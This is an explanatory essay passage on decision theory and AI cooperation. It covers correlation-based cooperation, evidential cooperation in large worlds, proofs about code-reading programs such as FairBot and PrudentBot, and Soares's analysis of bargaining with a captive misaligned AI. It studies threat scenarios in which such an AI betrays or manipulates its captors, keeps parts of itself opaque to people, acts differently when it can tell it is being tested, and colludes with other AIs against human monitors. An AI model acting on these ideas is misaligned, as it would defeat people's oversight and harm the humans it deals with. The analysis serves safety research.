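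An FDT agent facing a CDT agent also defects. The CDT agent will defect whatever the FDT agent's procedure returns, so *p* and *q* are both zero, and the FDT agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. By the same reasoning, an LDT superintelligence would have no reason to cooperate with people who choose as CDT agents do. Even if the AI has the right decision theory, the people it deals with must also choose in a way that depends on the same considerations.

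Correlation is also specific to particular decisions. A forum post, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, calls two agents "decision-entangled" if, in a particular situation, one agent's making a certain decision is evidence that the other makes some corresponding decision. When two perfect copies drive toward each other in a game of chicken, for example, one copy's decision to swerve is evidence that the other will swerve too. Agents who are less alike might be entangled in that game and not in others. A person and an AI could agree on every question of arithmetic, and it would tell neither of them much about whether the other would keep a promise. (Programs that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate, which doesn't require them to be alike.)

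A commenter on Soares's 2022 post suggested that how widely an agent sees herself as correlated with others may be a free parameter, one that her decision theory doesn't settle. Under FDT, an agent considers everywhere that the output of her procedure matters, but she can describe that procedure narrowly or broadly. Hardly anyone but a copy shares the exact program she is running on her exact observations, whereas very many agents might share a procedure like "deciding whether to cooperate with a stranger". Two agents who chose different descriptions would both be following the formula, but with different graphs. MacAskill raises the same problem when he questions whether there is a fact about which algorithm a physical thing is running.

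If this is right, greater intelligence might not lead an AI toward the broad description. Two agents who disagree about how strongly their choices are linked can't settle the question by observation, because each will make only one of the two choices and won't see what would have accompanied the choice it didn't make. A paperclip maximiser that drew the boundary narrowly could reason without error and still see no link between its choices and people's. How AIs draw the boundary may depend on their training, and researchers have begun to study how current language models choose in such cases.

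An AI might also settle early which agents it will cooperate with, by rewriting itself. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an EDT agent would choose a successor that tries to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with at the time of the change, and that looks for evidence about who they were. The successor wouldn't cooperate with other agents just because it was now correlated with them. For such an AI, the relevant likeness might be between humans and an early version of the AI, trained on human writing and not yet far beyond human ability. That would help humans only if the early version's choice was evidence about theirs.

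### When the players are unequal

The gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence makes the correlation weaker. A superintelligence might predict people's choices very well without its own choices being correlated with theirs. A chess champion who sees that a novice is about to blunder is no more likely to blunder herself. If the AI can work out what people will do from facts about them, its own choice may give it no further evidence about what they will do.

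Unlike the players in the twin dilemma, the AI will also know what the other side did, because it moves second, after people have built it. Finnveden points out in *Implications of ECL* that EDT agents can influence only things they haven't yet learned about, so they can lose influence by gaining information. An AI that updates on the fact that people built it will assign that fact a probability of 1 whether it betrays them or not, so *p* and *q* are equal and it has no reason to hold back. In this respect, its position is more like Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes than the twin dilemma. A correlation with its makers would give the AI a reason for restraint toward them only if it were also updateless.

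On the human side, correlation helps only if people take it into account when they decide. A company that builds an AI to make money, and never considers whether the AI would cooperate, is in the position of Soares's rock, even if the AI is updateless. Someone who refused to build an AI because she expected it to betray her would be in a different position, but she would also need a way to stop everyone else from building it.

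It also isn't obvious which human action corresponds to which action by the AI, since people decide whether to build something and the AI decides whether to share the universe. Finnveden's answer is to consider a more abstract choice, whether to follow a general procedure for finding a joint policy, which assigns an action to every agent. Each agent must expect to do better by following the procedure than by pursuing its own goals, given how much influence it thinks it has over the others. The policy should also divide the gains fairly and be one that others would naturally arrive at. This choice doesn't depend on anyone's particular circumstances, so a person and an AI might both face it.

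In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice gains on average if Bob transfers more than $2, and Bob gains on average if he transfers less than $2.50. If he transfers $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents, and Finnveden thinks this equal split is the most natural deal.

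More generally, let Alice's leverage be the benefit she gives Bob for each unit it costs her, and let Bob's leverage be the same for what he gives Alice. If at least one of them can adjust the size of their contribution, a deal that both will want exists exactly when

(Alice's influence over Bob) × (Bob's influence over Alice) × (Alice's leverage) × (Bob's leverage) > 1

In the example this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

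The formula is somewhat encouraging for cooperation, because high leverage can make up for weak influence. An AI gets nothing if nobody builds it, so people can benefit it enormously, perhaps at a modest sacrifice. If each side has only one percentage point of influence over the other, the product of their leverages has to be more than 10,000, which is conceivable when galaxies are at stake. But no amount of leverage helps if either side's influence is zero, as it is for an AI that already knows what people did and updates on it.

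Both sides also have to reach the same deal without talking to each other. Finnveden's calculations assume that everyone knows the relevant numbers and knows that the others know them. He is optimistic that some variation and uncertainty wouldn't ruin cooperation, though they would make fair deals harder to find. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which agents have to choose a compromise while uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. A person guessing at a superintelligence's goals would be bargaining with very little information, though the superintelligence would know a good deal about the person.

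When more than two parties are involved, some of them may cooperate at another's expense. Finnveden describes a game in which players A and B each have a button that costs the presser $1, takes $1 from a third player, C, and gives $3 to the other of the pair. If A and B both press, they gain $2 each and C loses $2. C also has a button, which costs her $1 and gives A and B $1 each. Even if all three press and then share the money, their total gain is only $3, so A and B can't keep their $2 each unless C ends up with a loss. They therefore have no reason to include her on terms that she would prefer to no cooperation. Humans could be in C's position if several misaligned AIs were strongly correlated with one another and only weakly with people.

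### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

An AI might be correlated with agents other than its builders. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld combined Hofstadter's idea with the view that we probably live in a very large universe or multiverse. If so, it probably contains many agents who face similar decisions but have different values. An agent who cares about what happens far away can take those agents' values into account where she is, and doing so is evidence that they will take hers into account where they are. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

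ECL relies on correlation alone, unlike acausal trade as people usually understand it. The agents exchange no signals, and none of them has to simulate another or make a reward conditional on what it finds. ECL also avoids the problem that the AI already knows what its makers did, because the AI has not observed what the distant agents do.

Large numbers of agents can make faint correlations matter, as in Hofstadter's game, but they also increase what each agent gives up by cooperating. Finnveden imagines Alice, a paperclip maximiser who can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, and Bob, a distant staple maximiser for whom both cost $6. Each has 10 percentage points of influence over whether the other cooperates. If Alice gives up one paperclip, she can make six staples, and Bob can make some number *k* of paperclips by giving up *k* staples. Alice expects to gain only if *k* is above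 10, and Bob only if it is below 0.6, so they can't make a deal.

Now suppose there are equally large numbers of agents in Alice's position and in Bob's. Each still has 10 points of influence over every agent of the other kind, but 20 points over every agent of its own kind. When Alice follows the deal, nearly all of the loss to her side comes from other paperclip maximisers becoming more likely to follow it too. Her side gains if 0.1 × *k* is greater than 0.2 × 1, so *k* has to be above 2. Bob's side gains if 0.1 × 6 is greater than 0.2 × *k*, so *k* has to be below 3. Both sides therefore gain if *k* is between 2 and 3.

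In a large world, the case for cooperation depends on how strongly an agent is correlated with agents who have other values, compared with those who share its own. If the agents on each side had 50 points of influence over their own kind and only one over the other kind, the product of their leverages would need to exceed 2,500 for correlation to favour cooperation. So an AI that was only faintly correlated with humans could have reason to ignore them, however many there were, because it would be correlated much more strongly with other AIs like itself.

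In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden thinks human choices are probably weaker evidence about the choices of distant misaligned AIs than about those of evolved aliens, because the AIs' minds and the decisions they are likely to face probably differ more from ours. He is unsure whether ECL gives people any reason to care about these AIs' values. If it does, he would be surprised if it justified giving a random AI's values more than half the weight of one's own.

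Finnveden also considers whether a person's choice is weaker evidence about people with different values, for example when one mainly wants to create good things in the far future and the other mainly wants to prevent suffering there. The argument for ECL is nearly the same whatever an agent values, so one agent's acceptance of it might be equally good evidence about everyone who considers it. But an agent's choice may be stronger evidence about agents who are especially similar to her, and those agents may tend to share her values. He guesses that a person's decisions are at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same ones. That guess is for humans, who have similar brains and often read the same arguments.

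*Asymmetric ECL* mentions a case that points the other way. Someone who follows EDT might believe that hardly anyone alive before advanced AI follows it, but that many AIs will. She could then have more influence over the average AI than over the average human. But the AIs would also believe that few of these humans follow EDT, and so would doubt that they had much influence over humans. The product in the formula would therefore probably still be small.

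DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. He also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents would plausibly be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, the prospects for cooperation between humans and misaligned AIs are poor, because their values differ by definition.

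Even an AI that practised ECL might not spare the humans around it, because it would be acting to promote distant agents' values. Finnveden says such an AI might give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone, but only if some distant agents care specifically about preserving civilisations like ours and value this more than other uses of the same resources. He doesn't think ECL significantly reduces the value of work on alignment.

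## How can two programs cooperate by reading each other's code?

The less alike two agents are, the less reason correlation gives them to cooperate. But programs that read each other's source code before they move can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being alike or trusting each other. Researchers have proved theorems about this case, so it shows fairly precisely what humans and an AI would need to cooperate without trust.

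### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined people who each submit a program to a shared computer, where the programs play the game for them. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read, so each person can submit the rule "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". If both do, the programs cooperate and each person gets 3. If one of them submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the other program defects and the person who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium because neither person could do better by submitting a different program.

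The people who submit the programs don't need FDT to cooperate this way. Each person chooses a program before the other program reads it, so the choice can cause the other program to behave differently. Even a CDT agent therefore has reason to submit the copy rule if she expects her opponent to submit it.

Reading code doesn't settle how the players divide the gains. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Ann and Ben could submit programs under which Ann always cooperates and Ben cooperates 40 percent of the time. Ann would average 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and Ben 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. If Ann switched programs, Ben's would defect and she would get at most 1. Humans could probably secure almost nothing against a superintelligence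 that was trying to minimize their payoff, so an equilibrium might leave them with very little.

The copy rule is also fragile. It fails if someone adds a comment to one of the copies, or writes one in C++ and the other in Python, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could list other acceptable programs, but she would have to identify them in advance. A human institution and an AI will never have identical code, so they would need a rule that depends on what the other side does.

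### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so a proof in arithmetic can establish what a program will do. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

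When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is not obvious. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, every one of them at first either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument. The programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

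Löb's theorem concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. For any statement S, if the system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. This is surprising because the condition seems weak. For example, if arithmetic could prove "if there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the Riemann hypothesis is true", it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

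The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Logicians know how to construct L so that it is equivalent to "if there is a proof of L, then S is true". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Then there is also a proof that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a routine computation.
2. L amounts to "if there is a proof of L, then S". Combining this with step 1 gives a proof of S.
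3. By assumption, if there is a proof of S, then S is true. So if there is a proof of L, S is true.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is L itself, so the system has now proved L. Since L has a proof, S is true.

To apply the theorem, suppose two people have each written their own version of FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Writing □ for "there is a proof that", the argument is:

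□A → B and □B → A

□(A and B) → (□A and □B)

□(A and B) → (A and B)

The first line describes the two programs' code. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. The second line holds because a proof of two statements together gives a proof of each. The third follows from the first two and has the form "if there is a proof of this, then it is true". Löb's theorem therefore gives a proof of "A and B", so both programs find the proofs they are looking for and cooperate.

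The argument does not require the programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that it also works for versions written in different programming languages, and even for some that search for proofs in different formal systems.

The outcome depends on which move the programmer made conditional on a proof. Suppose she had instead written FairBot's mirror image, a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, with the moves exchanged, shows that two of these programs defect against each other, although their default is to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and any proof about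 them into another proof of the same length. The programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and it gets 5 while its mirror image gets 0.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in that case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

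PrudentBot makes the second check in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against a defector, because the proof must rule out that FairBot will find a faulty proof that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't rule this out, since by Gödel's theorem it can't prove its own consistency. Each cell below gives the row program's payoff and then its opponent's.

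| | FairBot | PrudentBot | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator, just as Soares expects an LDT agent to defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a woman with a cold who is deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should go out and infect her friends in return for it not mutating. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly.

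PrudentBot needs the test against a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind bases its choice only on how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it cannot distinguish them. An AI built like PrudentBot would cooperate with people only if it could also prove that they would defect against an AI certain to betray them.

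No program of this kind does best against every opponent. For any two that ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects, so PrudentBot does badly against it. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal argument for ignoring it.

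### Programs with limited computing power

No computer could run FairBot as I have described it, because there are infinitely many proofs to search. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is very small, it finds no proof and defects. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two of these bounded FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough. Roughly, one argument of fixed length covers all large values of *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing that number down, which takes only about log *k* characters, so for large *k* the whole proof fits within the limit.

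Critch extends the result to any two programs that are "fair", meaning that each will cooperate if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The programs can otherwise be quite different. But each must search further when its opponent's code is longer, so it would have to search very far if the opponent were a large neural network.

He also uses the bounded programs to argue against CDT. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. What one prints can't affect what the other prints, so a CDT agent might think that either would do better to print "defect". But no program can defect against a FairBot that is cooperating with it, because the FairBot would then have proved something false. An FDT agent playing against FairBot would take into account that FairBot's proof depends on her output, and she would cooperate.

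Duclaux and colleagues have checked the bounded version of Löb's theorem with Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof. Critch had thought it reasonable to expect that a formal system could confirm one of its own proofs with a second proof whose length is roughly proportional to the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker limit for their system, in which the second proof's length is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first, and showed that this is enough for two bounded FairBots to cooperate.

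They had less success with PrudentBot. A bounded PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against a defector, and if the opponent is a FairBot, this means proving that the FairBot's search for a proof fails. If the FairBot searches all proofs of up to *k* characters, nobody knows whether proving that its search fails takes more than *k* characters. If PrudentBot uses the same limit for both of its checks, the answer determines whether it cooperates with bounded FairBots and with copies of itself.

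The searches would also take far too long. Even with an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters to consider. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what their programs do without running the searches.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that doesn't need proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Without the chance of cooperating outright, two copies of the program would simulate each other forever. With it, each simulation runs another until one cooperates outright, which takes 20 levels on average. Every program above that one copies the move, so both players cooperate.

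An unconditional defector that meets this program gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. The defector can still exploit the program slightly, because the program cooperates with it 5 percent of the time. But the program is simple and tolerates differences between programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that two such programs still cooperate in equilibrium if they use different small probabilities. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs that work by simulation don't distinguish between opponents that act the same.

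### What the theorems assume

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. They describe their setup as artificial, mainly because the players exchange source code with perfect reliability. The theorems assume that each player can read the other's code, that each follows its own code, and that someone wrote the code to reward cooperation. All three assumptions are doubtful when one player is a human institution and the other is a large neural network.

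People don't have source code. Barasz and colleagues think that governments and corporations may be closer to their programs than individuals are, but they don't consider the application straightforward. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and constitutions as programs, but bylaws reveal little about what a company's board will decide. A neural network does have something like code, which its owners can copy and inspect. But it is mostly a huge array of numbers produced by training, and nobody knows how to use them to prove what the network would do if it took over. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks, and they expect research into how networks work internally to help close it.

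In Tennenholtz's setup, the shared computer guarantees that the program a player reads is the one that runs. Outside that setup, an AI might let people inspect one network and then run another, or rewrite itself after the inspection. A government can likewise repeal the law that committed it to a deal, and officials can ignore a law that is still in force.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that two unconditional defectors remain in equilibrium however much each can see of the other, so transparency alone doesn't produce cooperation. FairBot cooperates because its author programmed it to do so when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Developers don't write a neural network's behaviour line by line, so training would have to give the AI an equivalent disposition, and people would need to adopt a matching policy toward it.

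### When only one side can read the other

Cooperation doesn't always require perfect transparency. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight simple programs, including a bounded FairBot. Each program received only a signal about its opponent's identity, and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. Programs that earned more than average became more common. When the programs required 80 percent confidence, they all ended up defecting if the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent. If it removed 48 percent, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. When the programs required certainty, they cooperated only under full transparency.

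The exact thresholds depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths, but full cooperation still occurs at high transparency whichever way the problem is resolved. The simulations also gave both players equally good signals, which is a more important limitation for the case of humans and AI.

Another of their theorems covers games where one player is opaque, meaning that she could replace any program she submits with one that looks the same to her opponent but makes any move she likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where the players don't randomise over programs, she makes the move that would be best in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that move is to defect. Her opponent would get 0 by cooperating with her and could get at least 1 by always defecting, so the opponent defects too. One opaque player therefore rules out cooperation, even if she can read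 the other player perfectly.

In a game between humanity and a superintelligence, the AI would probably be the opaque player. It might have learned how people and institutions behave from an enormous amount of human writing, and be able to predict them far better than they could predict it. If both sides sincerely followed FairBot's rule, the humans would defect because they couldn't prove that the AI would cooperate. The AI would foresee this and defect as well. Its skill at predicting people wouldn't help them, and in a real negotiation it could use that skill to work out which promises they would believe.

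Newcomb's problem requires only one party to read the other, but in the bargain with a captive AI, humanity has to do the reading. People have an advantage, at least while they control the AI, because they can run copies of it as often as they like, somewhat as Oesterheld's program simulates its opponent, whereas the AI can't run copies of a government. But Duclaux and colleagues note that a program observed only in tests can behave differently everywhere else without detection. Tests deter betrayal only if the AI can't distinguish them from the real situation, which here means convincing it that it has already escaped human control when it hasn't.

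AIs dealing with one another could meet the theorems' assumptions more easily. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that programs can be transparent to each other "in a way humans cannot". In the games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models already write programs that read their opponents' code. Duclaux and colleagues undertook their work partly because of the risk that AIs will collude. Some safety methods rely on AIs to check each other, and in their model, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma represents two AIs colluding against the people who assigned them to do this. If misaligned AIs could read one another's code but humans could not, the theorems would give the AIs a way to cooperate that excluded humans.

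## Can people strike a bargain with a misaligned AI they hold captive?

The captors of a boxed paperclip maximiser can offer it release, but they can't read its code well enough to prove that it would keep its side of a bargain. In October 2022, Nate Soares argued that the bargain would therefore fail even if the AI followed logical decision theory (LDT) perfectly.

He starts from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills both boxes without considering what the agent will do. An LDT agent would take both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 behind would gain her nothing.

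He expects most real attempts at a bargain to fail before decision theory becomes relevant. A superintelligence would probably manipulate its captors or break out. If it did neither, the decision would probably fall to an organisation, which would release it because competitors were close behind. For the sake of argument, though, he assumes that one person decides whether to release the AI and that it can't manipulate her.

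### When does keeping the bargain pay?

Count all the reachable resources as 1, and suppose the AI's utility is linear, so that half of them are worth exactly half as much to it as all of them. While it stays in the box, it gets 0. Let *r*₁ be the chance that its captors release it if it would afterwards pay them a share *x*, and let *r*₀ be the chance that they release it if it would not. An AI that would pay expects *r*₁(1 − *x*), and an AI that would keep everything expects *r*₀. An updateless LDT agent therefore pays only when

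*r*₁(1 − *x*) > *r*₀

Suppose the captors ask the AI for half of what it would gain from release but can't tell whether it would share, so they release it with probability 0.5 either way. Sharing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the AI and betraying them is worth 0.5, so it betrays them. If they would release it with probability 0.9 when it would share and 0.3 when it would not, sharing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and betrayal is worth 0.3, so it shares.

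The condition also gives the largest share the captors could hope for, since it is equivalent to *x* < 1 − *r*₀/*r*₁.

| Chance of release if the AI would pay | Chance of release if it would not | Upper limit on the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | about 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | two thirds |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | about 99% |

Only the ratio of two chances matters: the chance that the captors release an AI that would keep its side of the bargain, and the chance that they release one that wouldn't. Captors who became half as willing to release any AI would gain nothing, because both chances would halve and the ratio would stay the same. They have to become better at telling which AIs would keep the bargain.

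Soares imagines a captor who only partly understands her AI's code. The AI seems to follow LDT, so she gives it a 50 percent chance of handing over half the universe if she releases it. On average she would get a quarter of the universe, which is more than she expects from the next AI that someone builds, so she releases it. But she would have released any AI that looked the same to her, including every one that would betray her. This makes *r*₁ and *r*₀ equal, so an LDT agent has no reason to share and keeps everything. Her 50 percent estimate was wrong because she planned to act on it without being able to tell which AIs would share.

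People could be fairly good at telling aligned AIs from misaligned ones and still give a misaligned AI no reason to keep its side of the bargain. Suppose they would approve 90 percent of aligned AIs and 30 percent of misaligned ones, whether or not the misaligned ones would keep the bargain. A paperclip maximiser can't become aligned by deciding to keep it, so its chance of approval is 30 percent either way. Soares says the comparison must hold this particular AI's code fixed and test whether the captor's decision depends on what that code will do. But the code determines what the AI will do, so either *r*₁ or *r*₀ describes something that can't happen. The condition therefore depends on logical counterfactuals, and how to evaluate them is an unsolved problem.

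The AI also chooses whether to pay long after its release, when it may know far more about its captors than they knew about it and can work out whether they were guessing. Suppose half of its possible captors could tell perfectly whether it would pay them, while the other half would release it with probability 0.5 whatever it intended. All of them ask for half. An AI that paid everyone would average 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. An AI that paid only the captors who could tell would average 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The presence of captors who can tell therefore doesn't protect those who guess.

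### Why looking trustworthy is not enough

An AI that would keep the bargain has a strong incentive to show its captors that it would. Soares grants that such an AI might reorganise its own mind to make it easier for people to understand. But the AI would do better still by convincing them and then keeping everything. A promise, argument or show of good behaviour raises *r*₀ as much as *r*₁ if an AI that would break the bargain could produce it just as easily.

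Understanding most of the AI may not be enough either. If the AI has some control over its own design, it could leave parts of itself too obscure for people to interpret but clear to another superintelligence. It could then cheat people without their noticing, while keeping its agreements with the superintelligence, which would notice a plan to cheat.

Soares concludes that a captor could make the bargain work only if she understood the AI's mind in depth, and he suspects that anyone who understood minds that well could solve most of the alignment problem. She would have to verify that the AI would do good things because of a bargain, which he considers more complicated than verifying that it would do them unconditionally, and she would also have to check that what it promised was what she wanted. With that ability, she could demand much better terms. She could keep the AI in storage unless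 it wrote a new AI that she could verify would use 0.1 percent of the universe for paperclips and the rest for what humanity would want on reflection. If it refused, she could try another AI.

One advantage of bargaining over building an aligned AI from scratch is that the captive has a motive to help. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that the captor tell the AI to teach her whatever she needs to know to check the deal, and turn to a different AI if the lessons are unclear. Soares worries that every lesson also gives the AI a chance to mislead her. The suggestion seems reasonable if the AI can't mislead her, as the commenter assumed.

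### Would anyone punish the AI for cheating?

Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it is the extreme case of a captor who can't tell whether the AI will cooperate. An agent following logical decision theory (LDT) defects against the rock if she will never face any other player. But she may have reason to cooperate with it if other players will treat her according to how she would treat a rock.

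Soares gives the example of a world in which 10 percent of players are rocks that always cooperate, and the other 90 percent cooperate only with agents who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the usual payoffs, an agent who cooperates with everyone gets 3 each time. If she defects against rocks, the other players defect against her, so her best plan is to defect against them too, and she averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. More generally, if rocks make up a fraction *f* of the players, an agent who defects averages 1 + 4*f*, so cooperating is better as long as fewer than half of the players are rocks.

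A paperclip maximiser would weight each player it might deal with by the paperclips at stake. Soares points out that humans who launched an AI without being able to tell what it would do would be giving up all the reachable resources, whether or not it would cooperate. He doubts that distant civilisations would offer the AI half as much in trade, or that many would refuse to deal with it because it had cheated its makers. In his view, the way for humans to avoid being cheated is to become able to tell what an AI will do before they launch it.

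The commenter thought Soares was too sure about how much trade was possible. A paperclip maximiser competes with everyone else for matter, but another AI might want above all to prevent some particular kind of object from existing. Distant civilisations might have no use for that object, so they could offer the AI a great deal by agreeing not to make it, while giving up almost nothing themselves. Nobody knows which kind of goal is more likely. Even with the second kind, the AI would spare the humans who made it only if those civilisations cared what happened to them.

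### How a rival AI can underbid the captors

Even if the AI wants to keep its side of the bargain and the captors can tell whether it would, they may still lose the deal to a better offer. Soares notes that if other developers are close behind with similar systems, the next misaligned AI could ask for less than the humans do.

In the commenter's example, the captive wants paperclips, the next AI wants staples, and the next AI's makers will release it without conditions. The captors demand half the universe in exchange for release. If the captive accepted, it would get the other half, and there would be no staples. But it could instead make an acausal trade with the next AI, in which the captive refuses and stays in its box, and the staple maximiser, once free, turns three quarters of the universe into paperclips and a quarter into staples. Each AI would then have a quarter of the universe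 more than if the captive had accepted, and humans would get nothing.

Asking for less doesn't solve the captors' problem. If they ask for a share *x*, accepting leaves the captive with 1 − *x* and the staple maximiser with nothing, so the two AIs always have *x* to divide between them if they exclude the humans. This requires the captive to know whether the staple maximiser would keep its side of the deal, just as the captors had to know whether the captive would. A superintelligence might be able to work this out where people would fail, especially if the two AIs had similar designs.

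Humans keep some leverage because the captive loses something by waiting for the rival. The universe is expanding, so resources continually move out of reach. If a fraction *d* of all resources would be lost during the wait, the two AIs would have only 1 − *d* to share, so the captive prefers a deal with the humans as long as the humans ask for less than *d*. If the rival is six months behind, *d* would be very small, though the commenter thought it might still amount to a galaxy, or perhaps ten.

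If humanity were united and no rival AI existed, the captive could seek a better offer from alien civilisations expanding toward Earth. They would gain territory if the captive stayed locked up, so they could reward it for refusing humanity's offer. But they could not offer it territory that they would take too long to reach. The commenter concluded that humans could still bargain for a good future that lasted until the aliens arrived.

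The same commenter objected to Soares's idea of storing an uncooperative AI and trying another. Suppose the captors offer each AI 0.1 percent. If all the AIs that people might build had a policy of refusing less than half, and the captors gave in, whichever AI was released would get 500 times as much. Each AI therefore has reason to favour that policy before knowing which of them will exist. The captors could hold out too, but not for long if another laboratory is about to release its own AI.

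The commenter still thought that small bargains would be possible. If the box is secure, and the captors are immune to manipulation and can fully understand an AI that tries to be understood, then the AI can get out only by being the sort of agent that keeps its side of the bargain. In terms of the release condition, these assumptions put *r*₁ near 1 and *r*₀ near 0. The commenter called the obstacles to meeting them "massive", and Soares concedes that trading with a misaligned AI doesn't look literally impossible. They disagree little about the decision theory, and the prospects for a bargain depend mostly on whether anyone could ever hold an AI under these conditions.

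### Why not threaten it?

Captors who can't offer enough might threaten the AI instead. They could announce, for example, that if the AI betrays them and they survive, they will use their own resources to make things worse by its values. Soares replies that LDT agents don't give in to threats.

The same reasoning applies to a blackmailer who can predict his victims' responses and leaves alone those who would refuse. According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, everyone agrees that a person who could commit in advance to refusing should do so. An agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) refuses without having made that commitment.

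*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since she can always imitate one, unless someone is willing to take a loss to punish her way of making decisions. Nobody gains by threatening a rock. So she benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides but, he thinks, not from being able to respond to threats.

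This reasoning works less well against someone who would make the threat and carry it out whatever the agent's policy was. Call such people stubborn, and call those who threaten only if they expect it to work opportunists. Suppose giving in costs the agent *c* and suffering the punishment costs *D*. If she gives in, she loses *c* to every stubborn person and every opportunist. If she refuses, she loses *D* to every stubborn person and nothing to the opportunists. Refusing is better when

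number of opportunists / number of stubborn people > *D*/*c* − 1

If the punishment is ten times as bad as the payment, she should refuse only when opportunists outnumber stubborn people by more than nine to one. As with the rock, the best response to one player depends on which others the agent expects to meet. Soares accepts this, and his fairly strong guess is that most of the powerful agents an AI might meet would exploit it if it gave in.

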